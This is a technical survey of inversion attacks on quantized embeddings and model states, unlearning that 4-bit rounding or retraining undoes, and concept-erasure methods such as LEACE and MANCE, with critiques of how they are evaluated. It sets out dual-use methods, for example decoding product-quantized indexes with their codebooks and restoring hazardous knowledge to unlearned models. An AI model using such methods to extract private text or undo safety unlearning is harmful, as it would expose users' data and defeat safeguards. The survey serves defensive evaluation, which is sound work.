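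A state of 4,096 entries at 4 bits each still holds 16,384 bits, so the codes had enough capacity to distinguish these prompts. A more likely cause of the failure is that all entries in a layer share one scale. If the largest entry in a layer is 15, the 4-bit step is 2 and every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero, while the 8-bit step is only about 0.12. A few unusually large entries can therefore cause most of the ordinary ones to be rounded to zero. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may inflate the steps and that separate scales or clipped ranges would reduce the distortion, so a better 4-bit scheme might well distinguish these prompts.

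There is a step size below which collisions are impossible. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves a state with d entries by at most √d · δ/2. No two prompts can merge if this is less than half the separation margin m, which gives

δ < m / √d

For Llama's 4,096 entries, √d is 64, so the condition requires R to be less than about 2m at 8 bits and about m/8 at 4 bits. Von Strauss finds that the deeper layers, where the collisions occur, fail the 4-bit condition. States can fail the condition by a wide margin and still remain distinct, because it covers the worst case, in which every entry moves by the full half step in the worst direction. Von Strauss's claim that collisions begin where the condition fails is therefore too strong.

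Unlike random noise, rounding also always gives the same result for the same input, so an attacker who knows the rule can round the state of each candidate token before comparing it with the stolen one. The right token always matches, and a wrong one matches only if both states round to the same values. If two prompts share a rounded state, the attacker is left with two candidates, which is one bit of uncertainty. Von Strauss compared whole texts, not the alternative next tokens that SIPIT has to tell apart, so his counts do not measure how often this attack would find more than one match. Nikolaou and colleagues leave inverting quantized states to future work.

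### Embeddings in 8 bits

Operators of search systems often round embeddings to save storage. Seputis and colleagues tested whether this also stops Vec2Text, the attack that repeatedly corrects a guess until its embedding matches the stolen one. Their first method, absolute maximum quantization, scales each embedding x so that its largest entry becomes 127, and then rounds:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|)

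To use the vector again, the system reverses the scaling:

x̂ = q · max|x| / 127

For example, the vector (0.080, −0.030, 0.051) becomes (127, −48, 81), and reversing the scaling gives approximately (0.0800, −0.0302, 0.0510). The second method, zero-point quantization, also shifts the numbers so that the smallest and largest entries fall at the ends of the 8-bit range. This leaves fewer 8-bit values unused when a vector's entries are mostly positive or mostly negative.

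The two methods gave almost identical results. The table shows the first, with search quality measured by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the ranking of the top ten results:

| Dataset | Search quality | Vec2Text BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 → 0.281 | 59.1 → 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.207 → 0.206 | 38.5 → 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 → 0.245 | 63.1 → 20.7 |
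| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 → 0.844 | 35.9 → 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 → 0.256 | 56.6 → 24.2 |

Seputis and colleagues say the pattern arises because rounding damages the fine detail needed for reconstruction but preserves the coarse relationships needed for search. However, the rounding error seems too small to explain it. The error in each entry is spread evenly over one step, so its typical size is the step divided by √12. If the largest entry is four times the typical one, the total error is about 0.9% of the vector's length, and if it is ten times the typical one, about 2%. The Gaussian noise that severely impaired Vec2Text in earlier tests was 28% of the length. The second guess about Nabo Gass, which had the wrong town and day, was 14% away from the true sentence. Rounding moves a vector much less than that, so an attacker who had both sentences could still pick the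 right one.

The fall in BLEU is therefore better evidence that Vec2Text is fragile than that the rounded embeddings no longer contain the text. Seputis and colleagues used the released weights, which Morris and colleagues had trained on unrounded embeddings. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train on rounded embeddings or try to remove the rounding error, but they did not run such an attack, and nobody else seems to have published one for text embeddings.

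*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduces ZSInvert, a method for reconstructing text from embeddings, and cites Vec2Text's weakness on noisy vectors as one reason for developing it. ZSInvert recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the Enron emails tested, whichever encoder produced the embeddings. It relies on comparing embeddings, as search does, and 8-bit rounding barely affected search. Rounding should therefore have little effect on ZSInvert too, but this still needs testing.

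### Product quantization

Large search systems often compress vectors further by replacing groups of numbers with entries from a codebook, a finite list of vectors. Apache Paimon's *Product-quantized inverted lists*, a page of documentation for an open-source data-storage system, describes the usual procedure:

1. The system cuts every vector into m pieces of equal length.
2. For each of the m places, it learns a codebook of 256 typical pieces from a sample of vectors.
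3. It replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in that place's codebook, which takes one byte.

A vector of 768 numbers cut into 256 pieces of three numbers each takes up 256 bytes instead of 3,072. To answer a query, the system computes a table of distances from each piece of the query to all 256 entries in the matching codebook. It can then estimate the distance to any stored vector by adding up one number per piece from this table, without rebuilding the vector.

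Zhuang and colleagues applied product quantization to DPR, the search encoder on which they had also tested smaller vectors and noise:

| Stored form | Bits per vector | Answer in top ten (%) | BLEU | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers | 24,576 | 74.8 | 79.2 | 43.0 |
| 768 one-byte codes | 6,144 | 74.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 256 one-byte codes | 2,048 | 74.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

They conclude that product quantization completely protects against Vec2Text without making search worse. Limited capacity can't explain the protection, because a random 32-token passage needs at most 479 bits. The 768 codes hold almost 13 times that many, and the 256 codes hold more than four times as many.

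Lost detail doesn't explain the results in the table well either. The middle row cuts 768 numbers into 768 pieces of one number each, which amounts to rounding each number to one of 256 learned levels. Seputis and colleagues also rounded each number to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and their attack still scored between 16 and 27 without retraining. The 256 codes hold only a third as many bits as the 768 codes, yet BLEU was slightly higher with the 256 codes. If missing information had stopped the attack, the shorter code should have stopped it at least as well.

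The most likely explanation is that Vec2Text received the code numbers instead of the vectors they stand for. Zhuang and colleagues don't say which it received, but they report "embedding dimensions of 768 and 256". A decoded vector would have 768 numbers in both cases, whereas the number of codes matches those dimensions. Vec2Text corrects its guess using the difference between the guess's codes and the stolen codes. That difference is almost meaningless because code numbers are arbitrary labels, and two nearly identical pieces may be labelled 12 and 201.

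The reported cosines are consistent with this explanation. If two lists contain random whole numbers from 0 to 255, the expected cosine between them is about

127.5² / 21,717.5 ≈ 0.749

where 127.5 is the mean and 21,717.5 the mean square of such numbers. In the first version of their paper, Zhuang and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.748 between the target and the reconstruction's embedding for the 768 codes, and 0.767 for the 256 codes. The revised values are 0.772 and 0.782. Those numbers are what one would expect if Vec2Text were producing texts with nearly unrelated codes. They don't prove it, because unrelated texts can also have fairly similar ordinary embeddings.

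The attacker had probably trained on quantized embeddings, since Zhuang and colleagues say they retrained Vec2Text for each embedding model in this part of the study, though they do not mention product quantization specifically. But retraining on raw codes is hard, because the network receives thousands of arbitrary labels as if they were quantities and has to learn what each one means.

A thief could avoid this job by using the codebooks. The search system needs them to compare queries with stored vectors, so they may well be kept near the index. For this encoder they contain 196,608 numbers, less than a megabyte, and decoding a stored vector only requires looking up its entries in them. A fair test would train Vec2Text on these decoded vectors, and the published result doesn't measure how well that attack would work. The same study's secret multiplier lowered BLEU even further without removing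 any information. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) still lists such multipliers among the defences against inversion.

Morris and colleagues warned that poor text reconstruction, as measured by a low BLEU score, does not rule out inferring facts such as the clinical area or the treatment from an embedding. Searches of the compressed index found answers about as well as searches of the original, so a thief with the codebooks and the encoder could still search it for a particular illness.

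### One bit per number

Some systems keep only the sign of each entry, which makes the vector 32 times smaller. Even a 768-number embedding still has 768 bits, more than the random passage needs. Nobody seems to have published an inversion attack on these binary embeddings, so their safety is an open question.

A rough calculation suggests that the signs still give an attacker useful feedback. If two vectors are separated by an angle θ (in radians) and have no special alignment with the axes, their signs differ at about θ/π of the positions. For a cosine of 0.99, θ is about 0.14, so the second guess about Nabo Gass would differ from the true sentence at about 35 of the 768 positions. An attacker could embed each new guess, count the signs that differ and try to reduce that count to zero. Small improvements would sometimes leave every sign unchanged, so the search would probably be slower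 than with the full vector, and several similar texts might share the same code.

### Concept labels and speech codes

The same difference between graded and rounded values matters in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict a list of concepts that people can name, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. If the predictions are graded scores, two birds with red wings may get 0.93 and 0.71, and the difference can carry information unrelated to wings. When developers train both stages together to give correct answers, the first stage may learn to encode useful information in the decimals. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 discards the decimals. By the data-processing inequality, the rounded labels can't contain more information than the original scores.

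Hard labels also have a small capacity. Ten binary labels allow only 1,024 codes, so an attacker trying to identify one of a million equally likely images would succeed at most about 0.1% of the time. Ten graded scores of 16 bits each can carry up to 160 bits, far more than the 20 needed to identify the image. But a small code can still reveal a yes-or-no attribute. If one of the concepts is "wears lipstick", its label will often reveal the person's sex.

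Speech systems may replace each short slice of a recording with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and their designers may hope that the codes keep the words and drop the voice. The codes' limited capacity doesn't force them to drop the voice. If a system has 1,024 entries and produces 50 codes per second, each code takes 10 bits, so ten seconds of speech take 5,000 bits. Identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits.

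To test whether the codes retain information about the speaker's voice, one can train a classifier to identify the speaker from the codes and evaluate it on new recordings of the same people. The recordings need to be long enough to combine the little that each code may reveal. If each code revealed only 0.05 bits about the speaker, the 500 codes from ten seconds could together reveal up to 25 bits. A classifier's failure on isolated codes or very short clips is therefore only weak evidence that the codes from a full conversation don't reveal the speaker.

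### Rounding that restores removed knowledge

Rounding a model's weights can also undo erasure. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. A developer typically trains the model a little further on a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term penalizes the model for retaining the unwanted texts, the second preserves its performance on other material, and α sets the balance between them. One method, gradient ascent, makes correct predictions about the unwanted texts less likely. Another, negative preference optimization, treats those texts as answers to avoid.

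In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights, as many users do to run a model on cheaper hardware. With the methods that also protected the model's other abilities, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case with the novels, the share rose from 13% to 89%.

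Their explanation is that unlearning barely moves the weights. Developers train gently to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Common unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, while the original training of Llama-3-8B used 3 × 10⁻⁴. The rounding step for N bits, on the other hand, depends on the largest weight in a block:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.234 to 0.226. At 4 bits the rounding step is 0.1, so both values become 0.2. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so they become about 0.231 and 0.225 and stay different. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On Llama-2-7B, 8-bit rounding mostly gave results close to those of the unrounded model, while 4-bit rounding did the most damage.

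In this case rounding destroyed information, namely much of the difference between the original model and the unlearned one. It could not have supplied the unwanted knowledge. If the rounding procedure uses only the unlearned weights, the data-processing inequality implies that any information about the deleted texts in the rounded model was already in those weights, even though the unlearned model had stopped showing it in its outputs.

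Some rounding methods are tuned on sample texts, which could add outside knowledge to the model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning in models that handle both images and text, therefore excludes anything related to the target from those samples. It also counts a rise in correct answers as recovery only if matched control questions show no similar change, and it treats each rounding method as a separate attack.

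*QUAIL* (2026) formalizes the explanation, stating that rounding cancels unlearning with high probability if most weights have moved by less than half a step. This condition is too weak, because a weight close to the boundary between two levels can cross it after a tiny move. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a move of size u crosses one with probability u/Δ, which is 8% in the example above but almost 50% for a move just short of half a step. The two rounded models will have nearly the same weights only if the moves are much smaller than the step.

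The weights that do cross a rounding boundary jump by a full step, so rounding preserves the average change but adds a large random error. Small weight changes therefore only partly explain the failure, since the model's forgetting must also be sensitive to this error. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failure to sharp directions in the space of weights, along which a small disturbance is enough to undo the forgetting.

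### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed training with a higher learning rate but changing only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This reduced the recovery, although they found the method very sensitive to its settings. Several later methods also make larger or more concentrated changes. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) introduced LUNAR, which heavily modifies one type of weight matrix and leaves the rest unchanged. Rounding to 8 bits did not affect LUNAR's forgetting. Rounding to 4 bits restored a little of the knowledge in Llama-2-7B, made no difference in Gemma-7B and increased forgetting in Qwen2-7B.

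Other methods have passed the same test. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorization low at 4 bits on both the news articles and the novels. In *KUDA* (2026), models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge did not regain it at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding made them somewhat worse at other tasks. Plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect the model's other abilities, also prevented recovery at 4 bits in the tests on Llama-2-7B, but it removes knowledge by ruining much of the model. A low score after rounding therefore has little value unless the model still works.

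*DurableUn* (2026) tests seven methods that unlearn through small added modules, and describes a three-way conflict between forgetting, keeping other abilities and making the forgetting survive 4-bit rounding. Its method simulates rounding during training, so that the model learns to forget at the precision used after release. The paper wrongly claims that every published evaluation of unlearning assumes the same precision before and after release. Zhang and colleagues had tested rounded models in 2024, and several groups had repeated their test.

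Surviving rounding is only weak evidence that unlearning is robust, however. *RepSelect* (2026) tested several attacks on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Rounding raised the probability of a correct answer by at most 0.1 points for the paper's own unlearning method. But for every unlearning method in the comparison, the most effective attack was further training on texts chosen to bring the knowledge back, and anyone who can download a model's weights to round them can also train them.

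## Removing a concept and probing for what remains

A developer may want to remove one concept from a representation and keep the rest. For example, a company that sorts job applications might want vectors that encode each applicant's profession but not their gender. The developer can search the vectors for the concept and remove what they find, rather than rely on a bottleneck to drop it, and then train a probe to check whether any of it remains.

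For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes a score from the representation x:

f(x) = wᵀx + b

The developer chooses the probe's weights w and constant b to minimize a loss on labelled examples. The loss is usually log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the true label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores a concept by how much the probe improves on the best constant guess. If the representation is linearly guarded, no linear probe can beat that guess.

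### Removing what a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, uses the probe itself to decide what to remove. The developer trains a linear probe and deletes the part of every vector that lies along its weights:

x′ = x − w(wᵀx) / ‖w‖²

The old probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the concept in another direction, so the developer keeps training probes and removing the directions they use until new probes do no better than a constant guess. Each round removes one dimension, along with any other information stored in it.

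LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the change directly from covariances. Its condition is that the covariance between the representation and the concept labels is zero:

Σ_xc = 0

This is equivalent to every class having the same mean representation, a form of the condition that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) mention in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. The covariance between x and membership of class j is p_j(μ_j − μ), where p_j is the share of inputs in the class, μ_j is the class mean and μ is the overall mean. This covariance is zero only if μ_j = μ.

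Equal means defeat every linear predictor whose loss is convex. Convexity means that the loss of an average score is never higher than the average of the losses, and both log loss and squared error have this property. For any linear predictor and any class j,

average loss in class j ≥ L(wᵀμ_j + b, j) = L(wᵀμ + b, j)

The right-hand side is the loss from giving every example the same score, wᵀμ + b. This constant score is at least as good as the linear predictor in every class, and therefore overall.

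To meet the condition, LEACE replaces each x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W = (Σ_xx^½)⁺, where Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the representations and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Multiplying by W rescales the representations so that their directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. P projects orthogonally onto the column space of WΣ_xc, which contains the directions that covary with the concept. W⁺ converts the projected part back to the original scale, and the subtraction removes it.

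For a yes-or-no concept, let σ be the vector of covariances between the entries of x and the label. If Σ_xx is invertible and σ is not zero, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − σ · σᵀΣ_xx⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ_xx⁻¹σ)

The covariance of r(x) with the label is then σ − σ = 0. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that meets the condition changes the representations less, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the covariances and approximate for new data.

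### A concept stored in a product

A concept can remain in a representation even when its class means are equal. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product, c = ab. The covariance between a and c is the average of a · ab. Since a² = 1, this is the average of b, which is zero. The covariance between b and c is zero for the same reason. P is therefore zero before any erasure, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged.

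The best linear probe under log loss has zero weights and is right half the time, but multiplying the two numbers recovers c perfectly.

A linear rule can still have better-than-chance accuracy here. The rule "answer 1 if a + b is greater than 1, otherwise −1" is right for three of the four combinations. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the proof does not cover it. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) overstates the result in claiming that LEACE leaves no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy. Ordinary training would not find this rule, though, because its log loss is higher than that of a constant guess.

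Now suppose that the next layer of the network has two ReLU units:

| a | b | c = ab | u = ReLU(a + b − 1) | v = ReLU(−a − b − 1) | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At most one unit is active for any input, and neither is active for half the inputs. The layer also maps two of the four inputs to the same output. But a linear probe on this layer recovers the concept perfectly, because c = 2(u + v) − 1. This sparse, nonlinear layer therefore makes a linearly guarded concept linearly readable. It adds no information about c, which a and b already determined.

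The developer might apply LEACE again after the ReLU layer. Each unit has a covariance of 1/4 with c, so the formula subtracts c/4 from both. The pair (u, v) becomes (0.75, −0.25) or (−0.25, 0.75) when c = 1, and (0.25, 0.25) when c = −1. Both classes now have the mean (0.25, 0.25), so the layer is linearly guarded. But u and v still differ by 1 when c = 1 and are equal when c = −1, and another pair of ReLU units could turn that difference into a linear signal. In this example, LEACE never removes the concept, no matter how many layers the developer applies it to.

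Avitan and colleagues found that much of a concept often survives LEACE in real language models too. They took representations from the middle layers of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, applied LEACE, and trained a small neural network as a probe. The probe predicted the gender of a biography's subject with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Its accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B was 88.9%.

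### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

If a concept depends on products of entries, a developer can add those products to the vector and then use linear erasure. Kernels make this practical. A kernel is a similarity function that equals the dot product of two vectors after a fixed expansion into more features. For vectors with two entries, a and b, the kernel (γxᵀy + α)² corresponds to an expansion into six features, including the product ab. The concept c = ab is linear in those features, so a projection can remove it.

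Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, turned this idea into a method with three steps:

1. They approximate the kernel's expansion with 1,024 features, because some kernels correspond to infinitely many.
2. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from these features, while a projection learns to remove the direction that hurts the classifier most.
3. They train a neural network to produce a vector of the original size whose expansion matches the erased features.

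They tested it on GloVe vectors, which represent single words, labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, the accuracy depended on which classifier they used (chance is about 50%):

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings (%) | Polynomial classifier with fixed settings (%) | Small neural network (%) |
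|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 97 |
| Equal mixture of all | 49 | 98 | 97 |

The erasure protected reasonably well against the classifier it was designed for and hardly at all against most others. Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing the kernel or its settings changes the expansion, so removing the concept from one set of features need not remove it from another. The classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every kind of erasure, including linear erasure, so a test using only that classifier would have suggested that all the methods worked.

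Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the Gaussian version to Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They represented each biography with BERT, an older language model. After erasure, a linear classifier identified the profession 74.2% of the time, down from 76.9%. But the word-vector tests suggest that much of the gender information survived too, which makes the small loss less impressive.

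### Matching whole distributions

LEACE makes the class means equal. A stricter aim is to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class. The representation would then be independent of the concept, and no predictor could do better than a constant guess.

Saillenfest and Lemberger pursue this aim with LEOPARD, which projects the vectors onto r dimensions. Training chooses the projection that brings the classes' distributions closest together, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy:

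MMD² = E[k(x₁, x₁′)] + E[k(x₂, x₂′)] − 2E[k(x₁, x₂)]

Here x₁ and x₁′ are independent draws from one class, x₂ and x₂′ are draws from the other, and k is a kernel. The first two terms measure how similar vectors are within each class, and the third measures how similar they are across classes. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the product example, a projection that keeps a and drops b would remove the concept, because a is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of c. It would also remove all the other information that b carried. The developer controls this trade-off by setting r. LEOPARD works best after LEACE, because minimizing the discrepancy does not by itself force the means to match.

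Saillenfest and Lemberger measured leakage with standard neural-network probes and averaged the results over five runs. On BERT representations of Bias in Bios, keeping 150 dimensions reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% baseline, but also reduced profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%. They also tested DIAL, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and by whether they use African-American or Standard American English. Erasing dialect reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. After they erased gender from GloVe vectors, a probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 51.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

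Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues introduced in 2025, can change the vectors nonlinearly. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if two variables are independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and the concept while keeping it high between the output and the original vector. A second step selects which resulting features to keep, and the procedure repeats. A supervised version also uses labels, such as professions, for the task the developer wants to preserve.

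Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to using HSIC to measure how much information is preserved. Multiplying every vector by a tiny constant removes no information, but it can bring HSIC close to zero. Obliviator normalizes its measure, which helps, but a high HSIC can still reflect a good fit to the chosen kernel rather than how much information was preserved.

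### Giving the decoder the concept

Simai and colleagues replace that half with reconstruction. An encoder turns x into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the true value of the concept. Training minimizes

(reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives c as an input, so the encoder does not have to store it. In the product example, the encoder can keep z = a, and the decoder can use c to recover b as ac, since a · ab = b. The original vector holds two bits and the concept accounts for one of them, so one bit is the most that a code can keep without revealing c.

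The general result has the same logic. If z is a function of x and is independent of c, then

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so z keeps as much information about x as independence allows. The proof applies to discrete variables and also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is often untrue of real biographies, where profession and gender are correlated.

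The theorem assumes independence, so it guarantees how much other information survives, but not that training removes the concept. Simai and colleagues present it as a guarantee of nonlinear erasure, though they acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not reach independence.

Simai and colleagues also scale each code to length 1 before computing the penalty, so that the encoder can't lower HSIC just by shrinking its codes. As a result, the penalty doesn't apply to any information about the concept in the code's length, which a probe could still find if it receives the original code.

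On BERT representations of Bias in Bios, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, against a majority baseline of 53.7%, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Erasure was less complete for newer models. On representations from LLaMA-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was still around 63% when profession accuracy was 81%. For each setting, they trained with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run would be somewhat worse.

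### Small steps against a probe

Avitan and colleagues keep the original vector and move it in many small steps. Their starting point is that natural representations occupy only a small, curved part of the available space, called a manifold, and that leaving it damages other information. Their method, MANCE, works as follows:

1. It trains a neural-network probe to predict the concept and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to a vector would affect the prediction most.
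2. It finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and works out the main directions in which they vary.
3. It discards the part of the gradient outside those directions and reduces the vector's component along what remains. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.
4. It repeats this for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. In the product example, the second stage would erase c by deleting both a and b, although deleting one would be enough. The covariance between a and b is 1 when c = 1 and −1 when c = −1, so the variances differ most along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which together span the whole space.

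Losing two dimensions usually does little harm in real models, which have hundreds or thousands. Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts in the 13 language models: gender in biographies, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table gives the average accuracy of a neural-network probe. For MANCE++, the table uses the round with the lowest leakage among those that lowered accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession, by at most five points.

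| Concept | Majority class (%) | After LEACE (%) | After LEACE and variance removal (%) | After MANCE++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |

Erasing gender lowered scores on the control tasks by 1.4 points on average. Erasing sycophancy lowered them by 0.4 points, and erasing safety did not lower them. With the same five-point limit, MANCE++ brought gender prediction to within half a point of the majority baseline in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 attributes, such as wearing lipstick, from representations of CelebA photographs. With a three-point limit, MANCE++ reached the baseline for 39 of the 40 attributes when the control attributes were nearly unrelated to the target, and for 28 when they were closely related.

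For gender in Bias in Bios, the published results compare as follows:

| Method | Representations | Gender (%) | Majority class (%) | Profession (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | BERT | 99.4 | 53.5 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | BERT | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | BERT | about 56 | 53.7 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | BERT | about 56 | 53.7 | about 61 |
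| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | BERT | about 56 | 53.7 | about 74 |
| MANCE++ | 13 newer models | 53.9 | 53.9 | 1.4 points below original |

Avitan and colleagues' apparently complete success in the bottom row comes from a different and probably weaker test. They trained on 7,200 biographies and probed with a two-layer network, while Simai and colleagues used a five-layer network and counted the most accurate of three attempts. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores were measured with one kind of probe and are not guarantees.

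### When a probe finds nothing

A representation trained to defeat one adversary can still reveal the attribute to others, as Xu and colleagues found in fairness research. Elazar and Goldberg had already shown in 2018 that a classifier trained afterwards could recover demographic attributes that adversarial training had seemed to remove from text representations. Every study of nonlinear erasure described here therefore trains new probes on the finished representations.

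A new probe can miss information that another type of probe would recover. Simai and colleagues tested their erased representations with three types. On a version of DIAL labelled by whether a tweet mentions another user, always guessing the most common dialect would be right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer neural network scored 52.9%, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, 57.3%. On Bias in Bios, the support vector machine scored lowest. No type of probe was strongest on every dataset, so testing several and reporting the highest score is safer than choosing one in advance.

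Even a probe that could recover the information may not learn to do so in training. In a separate test, Simai and colleagues used MiMiC, an existing method that shifts and rescales a language model's vectors to make its output less toxic. New probes identified toxic prompts from the altered vectors 71.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% from the originals. But MiMiC removes no information, because it is an affine map with an exact inverse. When Simai and colleagues applied the inverse first, the probes scored 84.9%. The inverse is also affine, so the first layer of a neural probe could have represented it, but the probes didn't learn it. An attacker who knows the method can calculate the inverse directly.

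The MANCE results show a similar problem. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe for gender scored 53.9% after LEACE alone, exactly the majority baseline. After the developers removed two more directions, it scored 60.6%. Projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions can't add information about gender, so the first score must have understated how much remained. The probe had probably learned to always predict the more common gender. Scores that exactly match the majority baseline are common in these results, and each one might reflect a successful erasure or a probe that failed to learn.

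The testing procedure makes such failures more likely. The probe that guides MANCE's erasure has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps, but the probe used to evaluate the result has only 128 units and trains for at most 200 steps. Avitan and colleagues also use leakage on the test set to choose which round to report. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so picking the best of up to 60 rounds can hide a small leak. The photograph tests used only 300 images, which gives a standard error of almost three points for a balanced attribute. A more convincing test would choose the round on separate data and evaluate it with a probe at least as strong as the one used for erasure.

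### Scores other than accuracy

Minimum description length measures how hard the probe has to work, as well as how well it does in the end. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit the concept labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the probe predicts each batch of labels after training on the earlier batches, and the cost in bits is

−Σ log₂ p(cᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(cᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gave to the true label. If the probe learns the concept from a few examples, the total is small. A high total is supposed to indicate good erasure.

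Description length can rank erasure methods differently from probe accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM, an earlier nonlinear method, on Bias in Bios. Probes recovered gender more accurately after FaRM (58.8%) than after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (54.1%). But description length was also higher after FaRM (237 kilobits against 194), which would make FaRM the better eraser by that measure. Gender may have been harder to learn after FaRM but easier to predict once learned. An attacker with many labelled examples would care more about the final accuracy.

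The description lengths on DIAL are hard to interpret. The dataset has about 176,000 tweets, half in each dialect, so a sender who ignored the representations would need one bit per tweet, or about 176 kilobits. The reported lengths after erasure are between 309 and 336 kilobits. Either the probes were badly overconfident, or the totals include the bits needed to describe the probes. In both cases, a longer code is not evidence that less information remains, because the sender could always have used the 176-kilobit code.

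Another way to avoid choosing a probe is to measure what the language model itself can use. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that any measure based on probes depends on which probes one allows, so they instead calculate the information about a concept from the model's own next-word probabilities. By this measure, LEACE found a single dimension that held much of the information about whether an English verb should be singular or plural. But an attacker doesn't have to read the vector the way the model does, so this approach is better suited to explaining a model than to protecting data.

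One can also test for dependence directly, without trying to predict the concept. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between their codes and the dialect labels on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. If codes and labels were independent, about one test in 20 would wrongly report dependence. Each entry shows how many of 20 separate samples did:

| Vectors per sample | Original BERT, both tasks | Erased, mention task | Erased, sentiment task |
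|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 |

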